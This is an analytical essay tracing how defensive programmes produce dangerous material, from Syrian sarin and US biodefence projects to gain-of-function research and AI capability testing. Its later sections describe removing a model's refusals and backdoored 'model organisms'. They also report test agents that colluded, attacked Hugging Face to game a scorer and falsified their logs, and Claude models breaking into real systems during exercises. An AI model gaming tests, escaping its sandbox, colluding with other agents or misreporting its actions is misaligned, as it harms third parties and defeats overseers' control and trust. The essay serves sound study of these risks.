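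The origin of Egypt's gas is uncertain, but some reports trace the mustard bombs to stocks that British forces left behind after the Second World War. If they are right, Egypt acquired part of its arsenal almost by accident and found a use for it later. Japan had prepared its chemical weapons partly for a war with the Soviet Union, which also had gas, but used them instead on Chinese troops who had few masks.

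Syria is the clearest case of a weapon built for one purpose and used for another. From the 1970s its government developed chemical weapons to counter Israel, which had beaten it in war and had nuclear weapons. In July 2012, with Syria in civil war, a government spokesman said that it would never use such weapons inside the country and was keeping them in case of an attack from abroad. In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin hit Eastern Ghouta, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus. American intelligence estimated that they killed more than 1,000 people, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapon materials*. The government blamed the rebels, but UN and other investigators later attributed a series of chemical attacks to the government.

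Syria's 2012 promise not to use chemical weapons on its own people may have been a lie, and Bashar al-Assad's government killed far more people with conventional bombs than with gas. But if Syria had not built a chemical arsenal to deter Israel, it would have had no sarin to fire at the suburbs of Damascus. The arsenal's original purpose did not limit how the government used it once it faced a new enemy.

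Whether a government uses its chemical weapons also depends on how other governments react. The American Legion (2013) contrasts Barack Obama's response to Syria with the response of Ronald Reagan's administration, which played down Iraq's attacks in the 1980s. Iraq faced few consequences for breaking the ban and kept breaking it for years. Under threat of air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stock, which was most of what it had. But it kept a hidden part of the stockpile and still had access to chlorine, which any country needs for water treatment. It then used chlorine as a weapon, and in 2017 it used sarin again.

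### Milder agents already in hand

American forces used tear gas and herbicides heavily in Vietnam while their lethal gas stayed in storage. In 1965 officials defended tear gas as a humane way to deal with enemy soldiers mixed in with civilians, much as police use it on crowds. Troops soon found that it also drove people out of tunnels and bunkers into the open, where artillery and aircraft could kill them. By 1969 the army had bought nearly 7,000 tons of CS, the main type of tear gas, and the original justification no longer applied to much of its use.

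The herbicides came partly from wartime research on crop destruction at Fort Detrick. Between 1962 and 1971, American aircraft and troops sprayed about 19 million gallons of them to strip forest cover and kill crops. Agent Orange, the best known, contained a contaminant that has since been linked to cancers and other diseases. Price notes that the United States maintained that neither tear gas nor herbicides counted as chemical warfare. Most other governments disagreed, and in December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that the Geneva Protocol covered both.

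These agents were much easier to start using than lethal gas because they were in the supply system, local commanders could ask for them, and officials could say that they were not really weapons. Their use in Vietnam did not lead to anything deadlier, but Japan used tear gas in China before it used mustard agent there, and Iraq did the same against Iran. Both governments may have intended to escalate from the start, so the sequence does not prove that using tear gas led them to use mustard agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention nevertheless treats the risk as serious, allowing police to use tear gas but forbidding armies to use it "as a method of warfare".

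Russia is a member of the convention, and the latest findings suggest that its troops have broken this rule many times in Ukraine. In September 2024 a drone dropped a grenade into a Ukrainian trench. Laboratories designated by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the convention, confirmed CS in samples from the scene. Ukraine says it has recorded more than 14,000 cases since 2022, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) reports that troops needed medical attention in about 3,000 of them.

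The laboratory result is good evidence that the gas was present. The claim that Russian soldiers dropped it comes from Ukraine's investigation, which relies in part on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports that the OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, while Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication. Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. The total of 14,000 cases is Ukraine's count, and inspectors have not examined most of them. In 2024 the United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, which would be more serious than using tear gas.

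Western intelligence agencies think Russia uses gas to force Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches so that Russian troops can shoot them. American troops used it the same way in Vietnam. Small drones have made this easier, because a single operator can drop a gas grenade into a particular trench with much less risk that the wind will blow the gas back.

### Destroying the declared stockpiles

The United States kept its chemical weapons in 1969, and pressure to enlarge the arsenal succeeded for a time. The old shells were leaking and hard to move, so the army wanted binary weapons, which hold two less dangerous chemicals that mix in flight to form nerve agent. In 1983 the vice president, George H. W. Bush, twice cast the tie-breaking Senate vote in favour of making them, and production began in 1987. As president, Bush agreed with Gorbachev in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of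 their stocks, and in 1991 he gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. The Cold War was ending, and American commanders had other ways to punish a chemical attack.

Eight countries eventually declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the convention. Russia, which had the most, reported in 2017 that it had finished destroying its stockpile. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon, a sarin rocket, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the convention's extended deadline. People who lived near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado had objected to incinerators, so engineers had to develop other methods. The delay had little to do with anyone wanting to keep the weapons.

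The Chemical Weapons Convention has eliminated a class of declared weapons under inspection more completely than any other ban, but it reached only what governments admitted having. In 2018, a year after Russia reported that its stocks were gone, someone used a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and a local woman later died. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. An assassin needs only a few grams, which inspectors are unlikely to find. Egypt and North Korea have never joined the convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

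Syria's 2013 declaration proved false. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it listed (OPCW, 2026), and other countries destroyed the chemicals that left Syria in 2014. But inspectors had raised 26 questions about what was missing from the declaration, and by January 2026 they had resolved only seven. OPCW (2026) warned that the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemicals.

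Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened sites that his officials had hidden. In May 2026 inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared weapons (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Newsday reports that the OPCW's executive council approved plans to destroy some of them, along with ingredients for nerve agent, at a site north of Damascus. By September inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions they had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. On 23 November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to the state news agency (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

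Assad's government hid these weapons for more than a decade, despite threats, sanctions and the loss of its vote in the OPCW. The new rulers began to give them up within two years of taking power. These rulers had inherited the stockpile but not the officers and scientists who made careers from it, and many of their supporters had been targets of chemical attacks. Raed al-Saleh, the minister who announced the missile's destruction, used to lead the White Helmets, the volunteers who rescued victims of the gas attacks.

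## Dangerous pathogens and devices made to study a threat

A government that gives up a weapon still has to worry that its enemies may have kept it. This is the main argument for deliberately making dangerous pathogens and devices to study. Nobody can be sure that a vaccine protects against a new strain of anthrax without testing it against that strain, and if no one will supply a sample, the defenders have to make one. Companies that test AI models for dangerous abilities reason in much the same way.

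The defenders then possess the pathogen or device they fear, though usually in small quantities. Their own government may come to treat it as a weapon, and a thief or staff member may use it. A rival may also mistake the work for a weapons programme and start one of its own. The evidence is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others.

### What Nixon's order allowed

Nixon's secret order of November 1969 confined American biological work to defence. But the National Security Council added that this did not rule out research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required". The order gave no examples of such research and set no limit on it, though it required a committee of senior officials to review the programme every year.

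According to Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment*, each agency was judging for itself by 2004 whether its research complied with the Biological Weapons Convention. The Pentagon had a review group, but it did not answer to the National Security Council or to the State Department, which has the lead in interpreting arms control treaties. Tucker worried that an agency's own lawyers would feel pressure to find loopholes when its budget was at stake.

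For a long time officials read the order narrowly. In December 1975 Brent Scowcroft, then national security adviser, listed the activities the treaty permitted. His list included vulnerability studies and work on masks, filters and detectors, but not creating new pathogens or ways to spread them. In 1989 David Huxsoll, who commanded the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, told the Senate that the treaty prohibited research to make microbes more virulent or easier to spread. He also called it "absurd" to create disease-causing organisms just to test therapies, as Enemark recounts in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*. Within ten years American agencies were doing work that was hard to reconcile with either statement.

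### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed three secret American projects a week before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997 to find out how well a small Soviet germ bomb would spread its contents. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy such bombs. The agency could not find one to buy, so it built a copy without a fuse. A contractor, Battelle, tested the copy with harmless substitutes for germs. The agency's lawyers approved the project because its purpose was defensive. The White House learned of it only after it had started. Some of Clinton's aides doubted that the benefits justified the risks, but a review by several departments let it continue. After the tests, officials argued again about whether the project was legal and did not agree. The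 CIA closed it before Clinton left office.

Bacchus was a Pentagon project to find out whether terrorists could build a germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment without anyone noticing. Experts assembled one in the Nevada desert and made about two pounds of harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax. They apparently also wanted to know whether such a small factory gives off signs that would help intelligence agencies find it. Former officials said the Pentagon had not told the White House about the project.

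Jefferson concerned a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997. The Russian vaccine did not protect hamsters against it, and the Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate American soldiers with a different vaccine. The United States asked Russia for a sample but never received one. The CIA planned to make the strain but hesitated because it had no report of anyone trying to turn it into a weapon. In 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency took over the plan, intending to make a gram or less. Pentagon lawyers had approved it, and the National Security Council was about to make the final decision. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports that the Pentagon's spokeswoman said after the disclosure that nobody had yet produced the strain.

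Former officials also told Miller and colleagues that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the projects, although he was strongly interested in germ weapons. A CIA spokesman replied that the agency had briefed the National Security Council's staff and the appropriate committees of Congress. Both statements may be true, but no single official seems to have been responsible for reviewing all three projects together. One official who had heard about Clear Vision called it a test of "how far you go before you do something illegal or immoral".

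### Whether the treaty allowed the projects

The Biological Weapons Convention allows or bans germs and toxins according to their purpose, so a small amount can be legal if there is a good enough reason for it. Its separate ban on weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" has no exception for protective work.

Enemark therefore thinks Clear Vision was the project most likely to have broken the treaty. He points out that a rifle is designed to fire bullets, even if someone intends to stir paint with it. In the same way, a bomb that copies a Soviet design is a device for spreading disease, whatever its owner wants to learn from it. He considers Bacchus questionable because its germs were harmless but the factory could have made dangerous ones. Jefferson was the easiest to defend, since it would have copied a known strain to test a vaccine.

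The CIA could reply that its copy was incomplete and that a device built to measure how it spreads a mist is not designed for hostile purposes. A 1990 American statute supports that reading by exempting delivery systems made for protective purposes. But under that reading, any country could build every part of a germ weapon and call it research. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, gave this as the reason for its stricter language on delivery devices. Yet when Miller and colleagues described the secret research to him, he called it "foolish, but not illegal". Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the American arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation".

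A treaty with a fixed list of banned germs would avoid some of these arguments, but new technology would soon make the list obsolete. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) defends the broad definition for that reason. However, the broad definition requires inspectors and rivals to judge a laboratory's purpose, which is much harder than observing its work.

Secret projects also gave the government a reason to resist inspections. In the summer of 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have required countries to declare certain defensive laboratories and open them to visits. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to protect secret research was a significant reason, though the Pentagon's spokeswoman denied any connection. If the officials were right, work that began as a small precaution had created pressure to keep a capability and was influencing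 national arms control policy, even though no arsenal existed.

There is no public evidence that the United States used anything from these projects as a weapon or planned to. Between 1989 and 2001, officials did come to count more kinds of work as defence, but institutional momentum explains only part of that change. During the 1990s, defectors revealed the size of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, and terrorism against Americans increased. Even officials with no interest in a larger budget might have decided that they knew too little about the threat.

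### The anthrax letters

Within weeks of the disclosure, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and senators. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports 22 cases of anthrax between 4 October and 20 November 2001. Eleven people had inhaled the spores, and five of them died. The other eleven had skin infections.

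The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which American laboratories used to test vaccines. According to the Justice Department's final account, quoted in Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010), investigators had concluded by 2007 that the spores came from a single batch. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick, had made and maintained the batch. Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him. The government concluded that he was responsible and closed the case in February 2010.

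Prosecutors suggested that Ivins had feared for the future of the vaccine research he had spent much of his career on, and that an attack would make it look necessary again. If so, it was an extreme case of someone defending a programme he depended on. But no court tested that theory or the rest of the case, and his lawyers maintained that he was innocent. The FBI had also spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) includes a section on his elimination as a suspect.

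The genetic evidence was weaker than the government had suggested. Investigators had found several genetic variants among the spores in the letters and looked for the same variants in samples from other laboratories. The National Research Council's committee agreed that the results were consistent with Ivins's flask as the source, but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The same variants might have arisen separately in another culture. Even a perfect match would have identified only the flask, and many people had access to it. The FBI's case against Ivins therefore also depended on ordinary police work, such as records of his hours in the laboratory.

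These doubts are mostly about who sent the letters. They matter less to the argument that insiders are a danger, because the strain and the skill needed to prepare the spores both suggested someone with experience of biodefence research. Tucker reached that conclusion in 2004, four years before the public heard of Ivins. The letters are the best documented case of people dying from the kind of material that governments keep for defence. The government did not want to use it, but the restraint of presidents and generals, which had kept other weapons in storage, did not prevent these deaths.

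The government's response gave many more people access to dangerous germs. Annual federal spending on civilian biodefence was $414 million in 2001, and the request for 2005 was $7.6 billion. By June 2004 more than 11,000 people at over 300 facilities had permission to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most of this work was plainly defensive, and background checks keep out some dangerous applicants. But Ivins had worked at Fort Detrick for decades, and a vial is easy to carry out of a building.

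Larger programmes also mean more opportunities for mistakes. Goodman (2004) reports in *Biodefense cost and consequence* that in June 2004, researchers at a children's hospital in California were exposed to live anthrax because a laboratory in Maryland had sent it to them instead of killed bacteria.

### The warning of 2004

Part of the new money paid for the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick, which was to study germs that terrorists might use. In February 2004 its deputy director, George Korch, gave a talk at a military workshop on pest control. One of his slides summarised the work as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse".

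Leitenberg, Leonard and Richard Spertzel warned in *Biodefense crossing the line*, a commentary published that spring, that such a programme could look like an offensive one and might break the treaty. They were hard to dismiss as outsiders, since Leonard had negotiated the treaty and Spertzel had worked at Fort Detrick and then searched for Iraq's biological weapons as a United Nations inspector. Leitenberg told Goodman that the United States had already studied how to package and disperse germs during its offensive programme, and asked what remained to be learned.

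Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's institute for infectious disease research, thought the concern was overblown. He said the Soviet Union had made anthrax in industrial quantities and trained people to produce weapons, while the United States trained people to make vaccines and treatments. This is a fair answer to the claim that the two programmes were equivalent, but it does not address the warning's main point, which was how a foreign government could tell them apart from outside.

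Gerald Parker, of the Department of Homeland Security, answered more directly that the centre would not make germs more dangerous for "what-if type studies", but might have to if it had validated information that somebody else already had. This rule would have allowed Jefferson but not an experiment at Saint Louis University. Government-funded scientists there copied a modified mousepox virus that Australian researchers had described, and showed that drugs could treat it in mice. They then made a similar change to cowpox, which can infect people, although nobody had reported that an enemy was doing this.

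The argument for studying more than known threats is that a defender who waits for proof may have no treatment ready when the attack comes. Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, add that officials often have to choose which vaccines and drugs to fund using poor intelligence, and that experiments can show which dangers are real. Tucker doubts that scientists can guess what an enemy will make, because they tend to assume that an enemy would solve a problem as they would, and because there are so many possible modifications that most of their guesses will be wrong. He would rather fund treatments that work against many germs, and the ability to develop new ones within weeks. His objection is persuasive for invented pathogens but weaker for copies of existing ones, where nobody has to guess.

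The department also set up a compliance office and a review group to check every project against the treaty before work began. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007) explains that the compliance office was separate from the offices that ran the research, but that the review group consisted of the department's own senior officials, including some who oversaw the research. If they disagreed, the secretary of homeland security decided. More than 95 per cent of the centre's planned staff of 120 would need top secret clearance, so few outsiders could check these decisions.

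Foreign governments reacted to American biodefence, though mildly at first. European states made no public protest in 2001, but one European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it easier for other countries to pass off their own work as defence. The clearest example of alarm is a 2005 State Department assessment that China kept parts of an offensive programme, which noted that Chinese military scientists had published studies of how germs behave in the air. The American centre was planning research on the same subject. Enemark calls this a double standard. It also shows how easily a government can see a threat in research it regards as harmless when its own scientists do it.

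Alarm of this kind is well documented, and Soviet officers felt it after 1969. There is much less evidence that it has caused a country to build biological weapons. The Soviet leaders who expanded their programme in 1971 had other reasons, and Russia's later accusations about American laboratories may be propaganda more than an expression of fear. Tucker and Enemark both warn that secret biodefence could lead to an arms race, but neither identifies a programme that began that way.

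Openness would reduce the alarm but sacrifice some secrecy. Tucker proposed that the United States list all its biodefence projects, including the classified ones, in treaty members' annual declarations, while leaving out technical details. The United States had not declared Clear Vision, Bacchus or Jefferson. Governments are still discussing the idea more than twenty years later. In 2022 a conference of the treaty's members reopened talks on transparency and verification. *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* (Stiefel, Essix and colleagues, 2025) compiles the options.

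### Gain-of-function research

Civilian scientists also make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. Much of it is harmless, such as adapting a virus to grow well enough to make a vaccine. The controversy is over experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier to people or more contagious.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Both teams had US government funding and wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which changes in wild viruses health agencies should watch for.

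In December 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out of two papers on altered flu viruses the details that would let others repeat the work. The next month, flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. During the pause, the board reviewed revised papers and changed its mind, unanimously about Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 about Fouchier's. Both were published in full in 2012. The results were less frightening than first reported, because the ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air had not died.

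The experiments answered a real scientific question, because some virologists had doubted that H5N1 could spread between mammals. Their practical value is less certain. A list of worrying mutations helps only if countries quickly examine viruses from sick birds, and a mutation may behave differently in another strain.

Estimates of the danger differ enormously. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers, put the chance that a year of such work in one laboratory would start a pandemic at between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. If that pandemic killed two million people, the higher figure would mean an average of 2,000 deaths for each year of work. Fouchier replied that, given the precautions in his laboratory, such an accident would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Few safety calculations justify that much confidence, because people make mistakes that the calculations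 leave out.

Several such mistakes came to light in the summer of 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, had potentially exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. In a storeroom on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), workers also found vials of smallpox from the 1950s that had survived, like the CIA's shellfish toxin, because nobody remembered them.

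That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious through the air. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten. It ended in December 2017, when the health department began to require a special review of experiments that might create a pandemic virus. A panel had to decide whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would give the same answer. It reviewed only a handful of projects. It cleared work by Kawaoka and Fouchier, and the public learned of this from a journalist in 2019.

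The COVID-19 pandemic made the subject much more political. Scientists in Wuhan had altered bat coronaviruses, partly with American money, and it is still unresolved whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident or an infected animal. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy on dangerous research, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

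Trump's order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. It also called for suspending other federally funded research of this kind until a new policy was ready. Violators could lose federal grants for up to five years. In July 2025 the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Officials had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the September deadline. The suspension remained, and its reach depended on what officials considered dangerous, much as Nixon's order had left agencies to decide what research was necessary for defence.

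## Dangerous AI capabilities brought out for testing

As in gain-of-function research, companies that build AI models may have to make a model more dangerous to find out how dangerous it could become. They test models with capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computers or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Some evaluations consist of written questions, and testers compare the model's answers with those of human experts. Others are practical exercises, such as capture-the-flag challenges, in which testers hide secret information on another machine and tell the model to break in and retrieve it.

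### Why a weak attempt can miss what a model can do

A model can have an ability and still score low on a test of it. It may refuse to answer, need a tool that the testers did not supply, or succeed only occasionally. If a model solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 18 per cent in ten attempts and 87 per cent in a hundred, and a patient attacker could make thousands.

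Elicitation means using tools, instructions or further training to bring out the most a model can do. In 2024 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, gave existing models a debugger, room to reason and repeated attempts. The top score on one set of tests rose from 5 per cent to 100 per cent. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI abilities, cites a similar result from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that on certain tasks the elicitation method made much more difference than the model version.

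Even thorough elicitation cannot prove that a capability is absent. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are not good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

Rules on testing therefore require a serious attempt to bring out dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the European Union's code of practice, whose signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what people misusing the model could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's similar promise to match the resources of likely attackers, though its reviewers wanted the developer to specify those resources. The standard is sensible, but it means that testers have to produce more dangerous models as attackers become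 more skilled.

### What testers make

The simplest version of a model made for testing is one that doesn't refuse requests, often called a "helpful-only" model. Developers normally train a model to turn down dangerous requests, and for a test they omit or undo that training. They may also switch off classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor a model's work and block dangerous activity. A more ambitious approach is to train a version further in a dangerous field, such as hacking or handling viruses.

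Other researchers deliberately give a model a bad trait to study how bad behaviour arises and whether training can remove it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained models to write safe code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden flaws when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In 2025 another group produced broadly harmful behaviour in very small models and published the models for others to study. Such models are usually too weak to do much harm, like the harmless bacteria that the Pentagon grew in the Nevada desert.

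In an early demonstration, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, took a drug-design model that steered away from toxic molecules and made it look for toxicity instead. They did this for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats. In less than six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, as they reported in 2022. The scientists made none of them, and making a nerve agent is much harder than designing one. But the ability to design poisons had been latent in an ordinary commercial tool.

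### A worst-case test before a release

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, which are the numbers it learned in training, and change them. The developer cannot recall the weights or cut off a user. Testing the models only as released would therefore have missed much of the danger.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible. The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not have trained such a model from scratch. To remove the refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and it soon refused almost none of them while keeping its other abilities. They then trained it further in biology, using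 specialist questions and a web browser, and in hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

After the biology training, the altered model beat human experts on a set of long questions about making a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. OpenAI had also cut some of the biology material in the original training data by about half, but this had no clear effect on what the model could do.

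The hacking training achieved very little. The original model had not refused those tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. Every model tested, including OpenAI's stronger o3, scored zero on practice networks unless the testers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional-level challenges. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live network.

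They then compared the altered model with others. It did worse than o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests and about as well as o3 on a set from the nonprofit SecureBio. It was generally a little better at biology than the leading open-weight models, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had not given the Chinese models the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added.

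According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model had not reached "High", the company's threshold for abilities that would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release the original model. OpenAI did not publish the altered versions and described its method only in outline.

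This was a more demanding test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting refusals. But Wallace and colleagues note that the training data were limited, the tools were simple, and an attacker with better tools might have got more out of the model. The company that wanted to release the model also chose the tests and judged the results.

### The argument that testing creates momentum

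Someone who worries about institutional momentum could object to this kind of work in four steps.

1. A serious test requires someone to bring the danger out.
2. The work leaves behind a model, data or know-how.
3. Someone reuses what is left, or it leaks.
4. A passed test becomes permission to release.

People usually answer the claim that testers create a danger by saying that the ability was already latent. The biology results largely support this, since removing the refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the gain. But it matters who else could have brought the ability out. Anyone with enough skill and money could retrain gpt-oss. Outsiders have much less control over a model that its developer keeps on its own servers, so the developer may be the only organisation that has the dangerous version. A thief who stole the ordinary weights could remove the refusals fairly cheaply,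 so storing a version without refusals adds little to what a thief could get, while storing one that took months of specialist training adds more.

A model made dangerous for testing is easier to destroy than nerve gas, because it is a set of files and a company can delete every copy. But the company has to find every copy first, and a small item can escape an order to destroy it, as the shellfish toxin that the CIA kept after 1970 did. After deletion, the staff also still know what they learned, and the company has good reasons to keep its test questions and training data for the next model. *The Singapore Consensus* warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The testers are an interest group of sorts, but their interest is in having more models to test, and they gain nothing if someone uses a dangerous one.

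There is little evidence that such models leak. People have published many "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, but they made these themselves rather than stealing them from a company's test laboratory. The theft of EternalBlue from the National Security Agency is still a reason for caution, since a software company is unlikely to guard its secrets better than a spy agency. Defenders of testing answer that not testing would be worse, because a company would then learn of dangerous abilities only after they had harmed someone, and with an open-weight model it would be too late to do anything. That is a strong argument for testing, but it does not justify keeping the altered model after the test.

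The claim about permission fits gpt-oss, at least in part. OpenAI was already preparing the release and might have gone ahead without the test, in which case the test could only have stopped it. A more serious concern is that OpenAI's standard gave weight to how much the model added to what was already available. For example, if a company may release any model up to 5 per cent more dangerous than the most dangerous one already public, ten releases could make the public models about 63 per cent more dangerous, even though every release passed. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend looking at the total danger as well as the increase.

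Tests have also led companies to hold back. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and added extra safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a Claude Mythos model because of its hacking ability. These decisions suggest that the tests are more than a formality, although OpenAI still released its product.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

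None of the four steps covers what happened in July 2026, when the models being tested did the harm themselves. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of exercises for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task step by step. In each exercise, an agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw. OpenAI ran the exercises without the classifiers that protect its public products, so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. It intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

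METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had set up a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own commands on 41 of the platform's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

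The agents attacked Hugging Face as a result of trying to cheat, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to do it. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its exercises are impossible to complete in the required way, which they had not intended. Agents given impossible exercises looked for other ways to get a passing score, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret answers. But their chains of thought, the notes a model writes while working, show that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about that scorer. OpenAI was using no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

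In their notes, the agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90 per cent of those already active on the message board joined in. METR attributes this to an expectation that the attack would help the group cheat, and to a general tendency to help other agents. Some agents also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

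About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its classifiers off. As far as METR could establish, the research model was neither a version without refusals nor a model organism. So the attack came from a capable model in a badly designed test with some of the usual safeguards missing, not from a model that testers had deliberately made dangerous and then lost control of.

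The number of agents also made it more likely that one would find a way out. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them. If each had a one in 10,000 chance, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would succeed was about 86 per cent. Because the agents shared what they found, the others could then use the same way out.

METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the investigation and could redact the report. They could not run the research model themselves, and they relied on AI agents to read most of the records, which were too long for people to read in that time. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The scale of the attack is therefore better established than the motives behind it.

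People at OpenAI had chances to stop the test. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, in which agents were already exchanging messages and probing the network, but those on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI took the damaged system offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents found another way out. The quick restart is consistent with institutional momentum, but also with staff thinking they had fixed the fault. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling such incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages, which suggests poor information was at least part of the problem.

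The attack also shows how quickly a reassuring test result can go out of date. In August 2025, none of the models Wallace and colleagues tested could get through a practice network without hints. Eleven months later, agents were spreading through a real company's systems. Gpt-oss is much weaker than the models that carried out the attack, but OpenAI could test it only with the methods of 2025, and people who downloaded it can keep applying newer ones.

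### Claude's attacks on real systems

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It later found a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The safeguards against hacking were off, as is usual in such tests.

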